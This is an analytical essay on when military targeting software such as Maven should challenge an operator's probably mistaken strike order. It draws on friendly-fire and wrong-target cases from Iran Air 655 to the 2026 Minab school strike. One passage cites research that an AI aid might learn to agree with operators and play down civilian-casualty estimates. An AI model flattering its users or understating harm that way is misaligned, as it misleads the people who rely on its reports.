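# When a targeting aid should challenge an operator's likely mistaken order

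## How a strike order passes through people and software

A targeting aid is software that helps people find, check, rank or engage military targets but leaves the decision to them. The operator is the person who gives it an order, whether at a console, in a targeting cell or in command. Operators sometimes give mistaken orders, meaning orders for strikes they would call off if they knew the relevant facts. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 among the mistakes that persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. A targeting aid may have the fact that the operator lacks, and it can then challenge the order with anything from a warning on the screen to a refusal to transmit it.

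Suppose a targeting officer has to strike a rocket store. It is one of two long, grey-roofed buildings on the same street, and the other became a clinic in the spring. The officer clicks on the clinic by mistake and orders the strike. The target's file gives the coordinates of the rocket store, 90 metres away, and the clinic is on the no-strike list, the register of protected sites that forces must not attack. The system holds both facts, but the officer's screen shows neither. The officer would cancel the strike on seeing either one.

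### From nomination to damage assessment

The best-documented targeting aid in present use is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put its users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Maven shows satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. At US Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users question that data in plain words and work out courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has powered these tools, but in 2026 the Pentagon told its vendors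 to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to lift limits on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Maven serves a much older targeting procedure. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a doctrine manual on targeting, divides it into six phases, which run from the commander's objectives to the assessment of damage and may overlap. A target enters the process when somebody nominates an object that seems to serve the enemy, and analysts open an electronic folder on it. Maven contributes early, when its computer-vision models search images and draw a yellow box round whatever they classify as a possible target. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, these detections reach the whole staff in real time once the software has processed a satellite pass, which means that false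 labels spread just as fast. Nomination is also the first point at which an aid could raise a doubt, by comparing the object with the no-strike list and with other sensors' records of the same spot.

Vetting may come next, in which intelligence agencies examine what the object is and what it does, but only if the commander asks them to. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would draw analysts away from the risky ones. The agencies' answer is meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, and it does not bind the commander. Vetting therefore already works much as a software warning would, raising a doubt with the person in charge but leaving them to decide. However, a target that nobody doubts may never be vetted, whereas an aid could run at least a rough comparison on every target.

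A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire). Planners choose a weapon and an exact point of impact, and estimate the harm to nearby people and buildings. The commander approves a ranked list of targets. Doctrine gives the intelligence agencies another chance to raise concerns before the decision to engage, especially if much time has passed since validation. At this stage, an aid could calculate the age of the newest evidence in each target's folder and flag the targets that nobody has reviewed recently.

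Before a strike, doctrine calls for positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the target is a lawful military objective. The American manual ties this to observed characteristics, such as appearance, electronic emissions or the reply to an IFF signal (identification friend or foe, a radio exchange by which aircraft and other platforms identify themselves as friendly). Allies do not fully agree on the timing. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, Italy held that only dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that come up too late for the normal plan, always requires identification in the execution phase. On that reading, a planned strike could rely on an identification made days earlier.

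In Maven, the user selects a detected object, compares the available aircraft or batteries by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. Once a person approves, the system sends the target data and firing orders to the artillery units, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. The clinic case goes wrong at this stage. A challenge would also have the most information to draw on here, because the software now has the chosen point, the folder and the no-strike list together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want identification to continue throughout the engagement, so a new image could still prompt a later challenge while there is time to call off the strike.

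Damage assessment is the last step in the cycle and often starts the next one. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A mistake can be repeated at this stage. If the first weapon misses the clinic, doctrine permits a quick second attack once the miss is confirmed, and the second weapon would go to the same wrong building. An aid could compare the damage with what the folder predicts, because a store full of rockets should burn differently from a clinic.

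In the published accounts of Maven, people mostly check the software, with analysts confirming or rejecting the vision models' proposed labels. Palantir's list of six baseline capabilities, which CSIS reproduces and calls non-exhaustive, includes target management and computer-vision detections but no check on the operator's order. The parts for such a check exist. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes another Palantir platform, MetaConstellation, which the company claims can automatically notify users when conditions they have defined are met. One such condition would be that the selected point lies on a no-strike entry.

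### Days for a building, seconds for an aircraft

For planned air strikes, US doctrine allows 72 hours between the commander's guidance and the start of the day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list 24 hours for developing and nominating targets, 30 for matching them with weapons and aircraft (the two stages overlap), and six for writing the air tasking order, the document that assigns a full day's flights. The order is ready 12 hours before the missions begin. Asking an analyst a question takes a few minutes in a process that lasts days, and a fixed building will normally still be there when the answer comes. But the long timetable doesn't guarantee good checking. Staffs have kept much of this work in spreadsheets and slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep consistent, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that confusion between versions could harm civilians and friendly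 forces.

Air defence has no such margin. For example, a missile flying at 300 metres a second, first detected 30 kilometres away, arrives in 100 seconds. If the crew needs 20 seconds to classify it and the interceptor needs 30 to reach it, 50 seconds remain for the decision. A question that takes ten seconds to read and answer uses a fifth of that. Since the 1980s, the American Patriot and Aegis systems have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch that mode on. In that mode they are no longer targeting aids, because no person decides on the individual shot.

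Software like Maven is bringing the two timetables closer together. Commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images now get them in minutes with the detections already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Harper reported the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that US forces struck 13,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven could match one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as chosen. Shared among 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds per decision.

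These averages are a poor guide to any single strike, since teams work in parallel and some folders are ready long before the war. They are still relevant to how much checking a person can add at the end. An officer with 72 seconds for a building has little more time than the air-defence crew in the example, though the building will usually still be there if the officer takes longer.

### Four kinds of mistaken order

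Sorting mistaken orders by which fact the operator has wrong is useful because the evidence that could correct each kind of mistake is in a different place.

- Wrong identity. The object is not what the operator takes it for, as when a water truck passes for a missile launcher. This is misidentification, and the remedy is a better look at the object: another sensor, another angle, a longer watch on how it behaves.
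- Information out of date. The operator relies on stale intelligence, which was once correct but may no longer describe the target. A preliminary US assessment suggests that this lay behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, as Klare reports. Another look at the old file would only confirm the error; the aid needs the date of the evidence and something newer.
- Wrong location. The intended target is real and lawful, but the order points somewhere else, through a mistyped coordinate or a click on the neighbouring roof. The clinic case belongs here. A comparison between the order and the folder is usually enough to expose it.
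- Friend taken for foe. The target belongs to the operator's own side or an ally, and the result is fratricide, also called friendly fire. A US strike in Somalia on 28 September 2016 killed up to 22 friendly forces, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*. Strictly this is a form of wrong identity. It deserves its own heading because the correcting evidence lies in IFF replies and in friendly units' reports of their own positions, which the target's folder may not contain.

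One strike can fall into two categories. If the officer had chosen the clinic on purpose because a folder still described it as a barracks, the location would have been right but the information out of date.

### Orders given with full knowledge

Suppose instead that the officer knows the building is a clinic with patients inside, has no military reason to attack it, and orders the strike anyway. The order looks the same on the screen, but it is not mistaken, because no missing fact would lead the officer to withdraw it. A warning that the building is a clinic would therefore change nothing here, though it would settle the first case in seconds. The remaining question is whether any person or software should have the authority to stop an operator who understands what the order will do.

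An entry on the no-strike list does not by itself show whether an order to strike that site is a mistake. Germany attached a note to NATO's *AJP-3.9* pointing out that sites may be listed for policy reasons as well as legal ones, so attacking a listed site does not always break the law. An operator who orders such a strike may have missed the entry, may know of it and have lawful authority to go ahead, or may know of it and intend a crime. The quickest way to find out whether the operator missed the entry is to show it to them and see whether they withdraw the order.

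Two officers can read the same estimate of civilian harm and reach different decisions without either making a mistake or committing a crime, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out settling such a decision by numbers alone. An aid that challenged every order its own model scored as unwise would be disputing the operator's judgement, which is a much larger claim than pointing out a fact. If the aid shows that a target building is a clinic, an operator who believes it and fires anyway is no longer acting by mistake.

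### Flag, query, hold and refusal

A challenge can take four forms, which differ in what the operator must do before the order goes ahead.

| Response | What the operator must do to go on | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Nothing. A warning appears and the order proceeds. | A line beside the order shows that the chosen point is 90 metres from the filed coordinates and on a no-strike entry. The strike goes ahead unless the officer cancels. |
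| Query | Answer a specific question. | The screen shows both buildings and asks which one is the target. Nothing goes out until the officer picks one. |
| Hold | Get a second authorised person to release the order, or supply new evidence. | The order waits until another officer has looked at the two buildings and released it, or a new image has settled which is which. |
| Refusal | Do without the aid, which offers no way to release the block. | Maven, or whichever aid it is, does not transmit the order. The officer would have to send it by other means. |

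Going ahead despite any of these is an override. A flag takes no effort to override, which is a weakness in the clinic case because an officer working fast may never read it. The query suits this mistake best, because the officer knows which building was meant and can correct the error by answering one question, without involving anyone else. A hold would also prevent the strike, but it needs a second person's time, and in the air-defence example finding that person could use up most of the 50 seconds. A refusal would save the clinic too. But if the no-strike entry were itself on the wrong building, the refusal would be a false challenge, meaning a challenge to a correct order, and the officer could not clear it by explaining.

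The effect of a program's refusal depends on what else the operator can use. Defense One quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A refusal by one program was an inconvenience when an officer had several other ways to pass an order, but it may stop the strike altogether when a single system handles everything from detection to the firing order.

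### When the aid is the source of the error

So far the aid has had the facts right, but it can also cause the operator's mistake. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can turn a false identification directly into an attack, from decision-support systems, which do harm only if a person acts on their output. A person who checks that output is a real safeguard. This safeguard is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

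In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways an aid could mislead its users, including outdated data, sensor readings faked by an enemy, and a learned habit of agreeing with the operator. That habit matters most for challenges, because a language model that has learned to agree with its users would be slow to dispute an order. It might also play down an estimate of civilian casualties when an accurate one would complicate the mission. Rosen and Anderson-Samways draw these failures from experiments on general-purpose models, which show what could go wrong in a targeting aid but not how often it does. There is little evidence from the field. Shabibi found no sign that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Civilian harm rose there as the technology was introduced, but this does not establish that the software caused the increase.

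Wood and colleagues treat software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates or recommends targets. The distinction matters when one product does both and also checks the order. Suppose that in the clinic case the vision model had labelled the clinic as the rocket store, written the clinic's coordinates into the folder and put it on the target list, and the officer had then clicked on that label. The order, folder and list would all agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Only a record that the model did not produce, such as the no-strike entry or a report from someone who has seen the building, could reveal it.

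## What friendly-fire and misidentified-aircraft cases show

Air-defence accidents are a good way to check whether a targeting aid could catch a mistaken order, because ships and missile batteries record much of what their sensors receive. Investigators can compare those recordings with what the crew believed. In some accidents the equipment had information that would probably have stopped the shot, while in others it misled the crew.

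### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, they concluded that it was descending at a fighter's speed for a possible attack, when it was actually climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor.

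The mistake began with an IFF reply. IFF has several modes, including Mode II, which is military, and Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. Around the time the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military flights, the Vincennes received a Mode II reply from an aircraft on the ground there. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator linked that reply to the airliner. The ship soon picked up the airliner's Mode III reply too, but the officer coordinating air defence kept the military identification because Iranian military aircraft sent both. The officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones and the flight was late.

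Tapes of the signals that the Vincennes's computers processed show that the flight left at 10:17, sent a civilian code continuously and climbed steadily, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Data and testimony from another American ship, USS Sides, agree. The Vincennes's computers therefore had the correct altitudes while crew members were reporting a descent. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare it with the previous reading to tell whether the plane was climbing or descending.

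Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), reported that about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between the captain's first learning of a possible threat and his decision to fire. A challenge that took ten seconds to read and answer (an illustrative figure) would have used less than a twentieth of that time. The most useful challenge would have shown the aircraft's altitude since take-off as a rising line beside the order to fire. A reminder of the civilian code would have helped less, because the crew already knew about the code and had an explanation for it.

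Fighters climb too, so a rising altitude line could not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, but it would have removed one of the main signs of an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. So the captain would fire unless something contradicted the threat, and the altitude data that could have supplied some of that evidence stayed in the computer.

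Software could also have checked the Mode II reply, which came from an aircraft on the ground while the airliner was moving away from the airfield at several miles a minute. By comparing the two positions, it could have flagged the growing gap before anyone proposed firing.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Another aircraft had evidence on board that could have stopped the attack. The Air Force investigated, and the US General Accounting Office reviewed that investigation for Congress in 1997.

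The pilots did not expect friendly aircraft in the area. They flew past the helicopters to look at them and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq flew. External fuel tanks made the Black Hawks look more like Hinds. Their IFF sets were sending the code for flights over Turkey instead of the one for Iraq. When the lead pilot tried the encrypted military mode, a friendly reply appeared only briefly.

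An AWACS, a large radar aircraft that directs others, was controlling the area. Its crew had been in contact with the helicopters and tracked them as friendly, although the tracks faded when the helicopters flew low among mountains. IFF returns from the helicopters appeared on the AWACS's screens again shortly before the attack, but none of its controllers warned the fighters.

The pilots fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact, and they could have waited because the helicopters were not attacking anyone. An aid aboard the AWACS could have compared the position that the lead pilot reported with the last friendly track in that valley, then prompted a controller to check whether the contacts were the Army helicopters. The controller would still have had to radio that doubt to the pilots. By then they had also seen the helicopters, and a faint warning might not have outweighed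 what they saw. Holding fire until the controllers had accounted for the Black Hawks would have been more likely to prevent the shootdown, and the delay would have done little harm.

### Two Patriot errors, 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry summary, the Patriot system itself had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at the battery.

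The software's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile covered such missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry found them much too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's crew sent an IFF query and got no answer, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's set. They also lacked the communications equipment to connect to their battalion and its wider picture of the sky. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, which makes automation bias more likely.

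As with the clinic that a vision model had labelled a rocket store, the order matched the software's own record, so only outside evidence, such as a list of aircraft due home on that route, could have exposed the error. Waiting might also have saved the Tornado. The inquiry judged that the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But a real missile would have kept approaching during the delay, so holding fire would have risked the battery crew's lives.

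On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Ballistic missiles and fighters fly so differently that an independent radar should have shown the mistake quickly. A second Patriot radar would have been a weaker check, because it would have run the same software and could have made the same error.

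In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed poorly in the 2003 Iraq campaign and that Patriot missile operations had relied too heavily on automation.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed the first, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missed the second. The Gettysburg's crew believed both were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the ships that night. They also thought all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

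Two systems should have marked the jets as friendly. Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down from about six to nine that evening and had worked badly for weeks. The ship's IFF had also been failing on and off, and the people on watch did not know it was out of action, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the investigation. At about the same time, the watch was changing over, a helicopter landing forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and a radar aircraft overhead had a fault, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The two jets appeared on the ship's screens as “unknown”.

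Investigators still held that the captain had enough information to know better, and called the decision to fire “neither reasonable nor prudent”. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions, so outsiders cannot fully trace how the investigators weighed the evidence. It is clear, however, that the carrier was waiting for both jets to land.

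Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial account, goes further. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it before the Navy published its findings. He says one operator on the Gettysburg had earlier received a valid friendly reply from the jet. Another had recognised its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist. If Eyer is right, at least three people had correctly identified the jet as friendly, but none of them got that information to the captain. A flag on one more console could also have failed to reach the captain.

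Station HYPO also describes a safeguard the ship already had that comes close to a refusal. Before any missile launch, the system automatically sends an encrypted IFF query and blocks the crew from firing at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. The safeguard works only if the reply arrives, and in this case the launch went ahead with a faulty IFF set.

When IFF equipment is failing, a missing reply is weak evidence that a contact is hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or an enemy missile, and that a missile never replies. If a working set receives replies from 98 of every 100 friendly jets, a missing reply leaves about a 2 per cent chance that the contact is friendly. If a faulty set receives replies from only 50, that chance is about 33 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases. An aid that had kept a record of the recent failures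 could have warned the captain that the missing reply was weak evidence, without knowing what the contact was.

The time available before the first shot is harder to determine. The Gettysburg fired at the second jet 92 seconds after that shot, according to WVTF's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). Someone called over the radio, “Stop shooting at us.” The strike group's battle watch captain had the power to halt an engagement but gave no such order for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The Gettysburg was about to attack a third jet but stopped when somebody on board shouted “abort”.

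One person's shouted challenge did work, though it came late. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they think a senior officer is making a mistake. An aid could support this by showing any crew member's objection directly to the captain and holding the next launch until the captain responds. Because real missiles were in the air that night, the captain would have needed a way to release such a hold within seconds.

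Reports differ on how the second jet survived. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before it would have hit. According to accounts based on the aircrew's testimony, the missile burned out, passed just behind the jet and exploded in the water. If the Associated Press is right, a challenge can still be useful after launch, but the aircrew's version is more detailed and does not attribute the miss to the ship.

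The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem affected other ships, so their crews may also have been wrongly treating the lack of an IFF reply as a reliable sign that an aircraft was not friendly.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The official record is much less detailed for the three American F-15Es lost on the third day of the war with Iran. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, confirms that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and that all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said at the time that the cause was under investigation.

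Everything more specific comes from the press. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. In March 2026, TWZ found that report consistent with the damage visible on one aircraft but could not confirm it. In June, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) still described the single-fighter account as uncorroborated. The Iranian pilots claimed that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait in two F-5 fighters and that this had confused the defenders. Their account appeared on Iranian state television and deserves caution. If it is true, the Kuwaitis had good reason to expect enemy fighters that day.

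It is not known what the Kuwaiti side's equipment held or whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US Air Force pilot said that a pilot on air defence should first send an IFF query, then go and look at the aircraft if no friendly answer comes back. The former pilot also found it hard to see how anyone could confuse an F-15E with an Iranian aircraft. These comments give little evidence of what actually happened.

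If one fighter did fire all three missiles, a targeting aid could have challenged the pilot before each launch. Even if it missed the first error, it could have prompted the pilot before the second launch to check whether the target was flying in formation with friendly aircraft or had made any hostile move. The F-15E crews may have been unable to raise the alarm themselves. TWZ points out that heat-seeking missiles, if the Kuwaiti pilot used them, would have given the crews no warning until the first one exploded.

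### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

A US Air Force F-16 went down off the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, in a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the ejection to “incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft”. A full investigation is under way. CENTCOM did not identify the other aircraft or say whether anything had hit the F-16 (The Jerusalem Post, *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*).

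Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported a day earlier that people familiar with the initial review suspected another American fighter was responsible. Iran's military, citing data from its air defences, said a missile from a second F-16 was responsible. None of these accounts describes what the other crew believed, the state of the IFF equipment or how much time was available. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a CENTCOM statement that Iranian forces had launched several drones and missiles at shipping and American forces beforehand. That suggests a crew under pressure and expecting threats, but does not show what an aid could have told them.

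*US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026) reports that American officials at first treated the loss as a probable Iranian missile strike, which could have increased the pressure on President Trump to retaliate. An order to retaliate on that basis would also have been mistaken, because the people giving it would have been wrong about who fired. An aid that handles such orders could at least show whether the cause of the loss is confirmed or only suspected.

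### Why nobody can state a reliable rate

The best-known figure for friendly fire comes from the 1991 Gulf War. In *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment attributed 35 of 146 American combat deaths, or 24 per cent, to friendly fire. It also argued that the rate in earlier wars was probably well above the often-quoted 2 per cent.

The 24 per cent is a share of deaths, so it depends on how many Americans the enemy killed as well as on how many died from friendly fire. Iraqi forces killed relatively few Americans in 1991. If they had killed three times as many, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have made up under 10 per cent of the total, with no improvement in target identification.

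Deaths are also a poor measure of the recent cases. Between December 2024 and December 2026, American and Kuwaiti forces brought down five American fighters in three incidents, if CENTCOM's preliminary assessment of the F-16 holds. All the crews survived, so the measure used for 1991 would leave these incidents out.

A more useful figure would be the number of wrong shots per hundred decisions to shoot, or per thousand friendly aircraft that a crew had to identify, but nobody publishes such counts. The Defense Science Board's 2005 report gives an idea of the scale. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 campaign, within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so a Patriot could have misidentified a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions. The two shootdowns were a tiny proportion of these, but they killed three airmen. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack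 US Navy forces more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg's error, but we would also need to know how often ships fired and how often they correctly held back.

Most near misses go unrecorded. The public knows that the Gettysburg targeted a third jet because the Navy was already investigating the first two. In another near miss, in February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, but a technical fault kept the missiles from reaching it, according to Business Insider. When a crew member catches the error seconds before launch, there may be no record of it beyond the crew's memory.

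Classification is also a problem. For two days the F-16 looked like an Iranian success, and without a review the statistics might still have counted it as one. Lee reports that the Pentagon has also announced it will replace the phrase “friendly fire” with “incorrect targeting.” Anyone compiling figures from now on will have to search for both terms, and the new one could also describe a strike on the wrong building.

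Investigators study disasters and seldom look at correct decisions, which is the most serious gap in this evidence for designing a targeting aid. The jets in the Gettysburg case gave no IFF reply, but cruise missiles don't give one either. An aid that challenged every shot at a contact that gave no reply would have caught this error and also challenged every correct shot at a missile. Accident reports leave out those correct shots, so they cannot show how many false challenges a rule would produce.

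### Sorting the cases by what the equipment held

The table below includes the basis for each entry because the two 2026 cases lack published findings. The Gettysburg case belongs partly in two groups because the strike group had correct information, but the ship's own identification equipment was faulty. None of the investigated cases clearly falls into the group where nobody had the data. Hindsight may explain some of this, since an investigator with months to search will often find a fact that a crew with one minute could not.

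| Group | Case and basis | What the equipment held | Could a challenge have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct data present but unused | Iran Air 655, 1988 (official investigation) | The ship's own computers recorded a steady climb and a civilian code | Probably, by showing the altitude trend; there were over three minutes |
| Correct data present but unused | Black Hawks, 1994 (official investigation) | The AWACS had tracked the helicopters as friendly and received their IFF returns | Probably, if a controller had passed it to the pilots; there were about eight minutes |
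| Correct data partly present, and the aid faulty | USS Gettysburg, 2024 (official investigation, redacted) | The jets showed as “unknown”, with IFF out of action; the carrier was expecting them | Yes for the second jet, 92 seconds after the first shot; less certain for the first |
| The aid was wrong | Tornado, 2003 (official inquiry) | The Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile | Only with outside data or a short delay; there was about one minute |
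| The aid was wrong | F/A-18, 2003 (official findings) | The Patriot system reported a ballistic missile | Only with data from an independent sensor |
| Nobody had the data | None of the investigated cases | | |
| Not yet established | Three F-15Es, March 2026 (brief official statement; details from the press) | Unknown, including whether IFF was on | Possibly between shots, if one fighter fired all three missiles |
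| Not yet established | F-16, December 2026 (preliminary assessment) | Unknown | Unknown |

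## How old or misread intelligence led to strikes on the wrong site

People planning a strike on a building have days, and sometimes years, to notice that the target is wrong, while an air-defence crew may have only a minute to correct a mistake. Even so, American forces have bombed an embassy, a hospital and, by most accounts, a school in error.

A warning can prevent such a strike only if somebody or something detects the error, the warning reaches a person who can stop the strike, and that person acts on it. Software that detects errors well won't help if its warnings reach only an analyst with no say over the target, or a commander who has already decided to go ahead.

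### The school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils into an interior prayer room after the first impact and called parents to collect them, and the next missile hit that room.

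EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* reports that a UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. It says that by June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military.

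The school stood on land that had once belonged to the Guard's compound, across from a naval base. By 2017, walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg investigation that reported these details. The newsletter's headline names only AI as a cause, but its text lists old intelligence and staff cuts alongside reliance on AI.

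In 2019, seven years before the strike, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the US military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, also reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

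The database, known as MIDB, makes this kind of failure likely. It dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases, so a correction spreads only if somebody types it in again. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

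### A picture that may already have shown a school

The target was based on seven-year-old images, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder cites. That would date them to about 2019, some two years after the walls went up and a year after the playground markings were visible from space. If these dates are right, the old images already showed a school, and the error was partly one of misreading. Someone who looked at them without assuming that the label was correct could have found the error without new satellite images.

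It is hard to say how obvious the signs were. Erfan calls the 2018 image unmistakable, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), whose sources include former military officials, describes the changes as subtle. Hindsight may explain the difference, since a football pitch is easier to recognise once you know there is a school beside it. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, which needed no interpretation, so a simple search outside the military's own files would have raised a doubt.

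Early reports allowed for a different explanation. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post in March that the building was on an American target list, and one of them said officials had identified it as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but did not know whether the missiles had hit the school by mistake or officials had confused it with the depot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

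If the missiles were meant for a depot elsewhere, the order had the wrong location, as in the clinic case. Later reporting points to outdated intelligence instead. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school site as a Guard facility, so comparing the order with the target's folder would not have revealed the mistake.

### How the entry survived until the strike

In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official said that specialist analysts designate targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but that nobody necessarily looks at an entry again until a strike is under consideration. According to The New York Times (2026), Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such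 as China and North Korea, so a file on a naval base in Minab could easily go unread for years.

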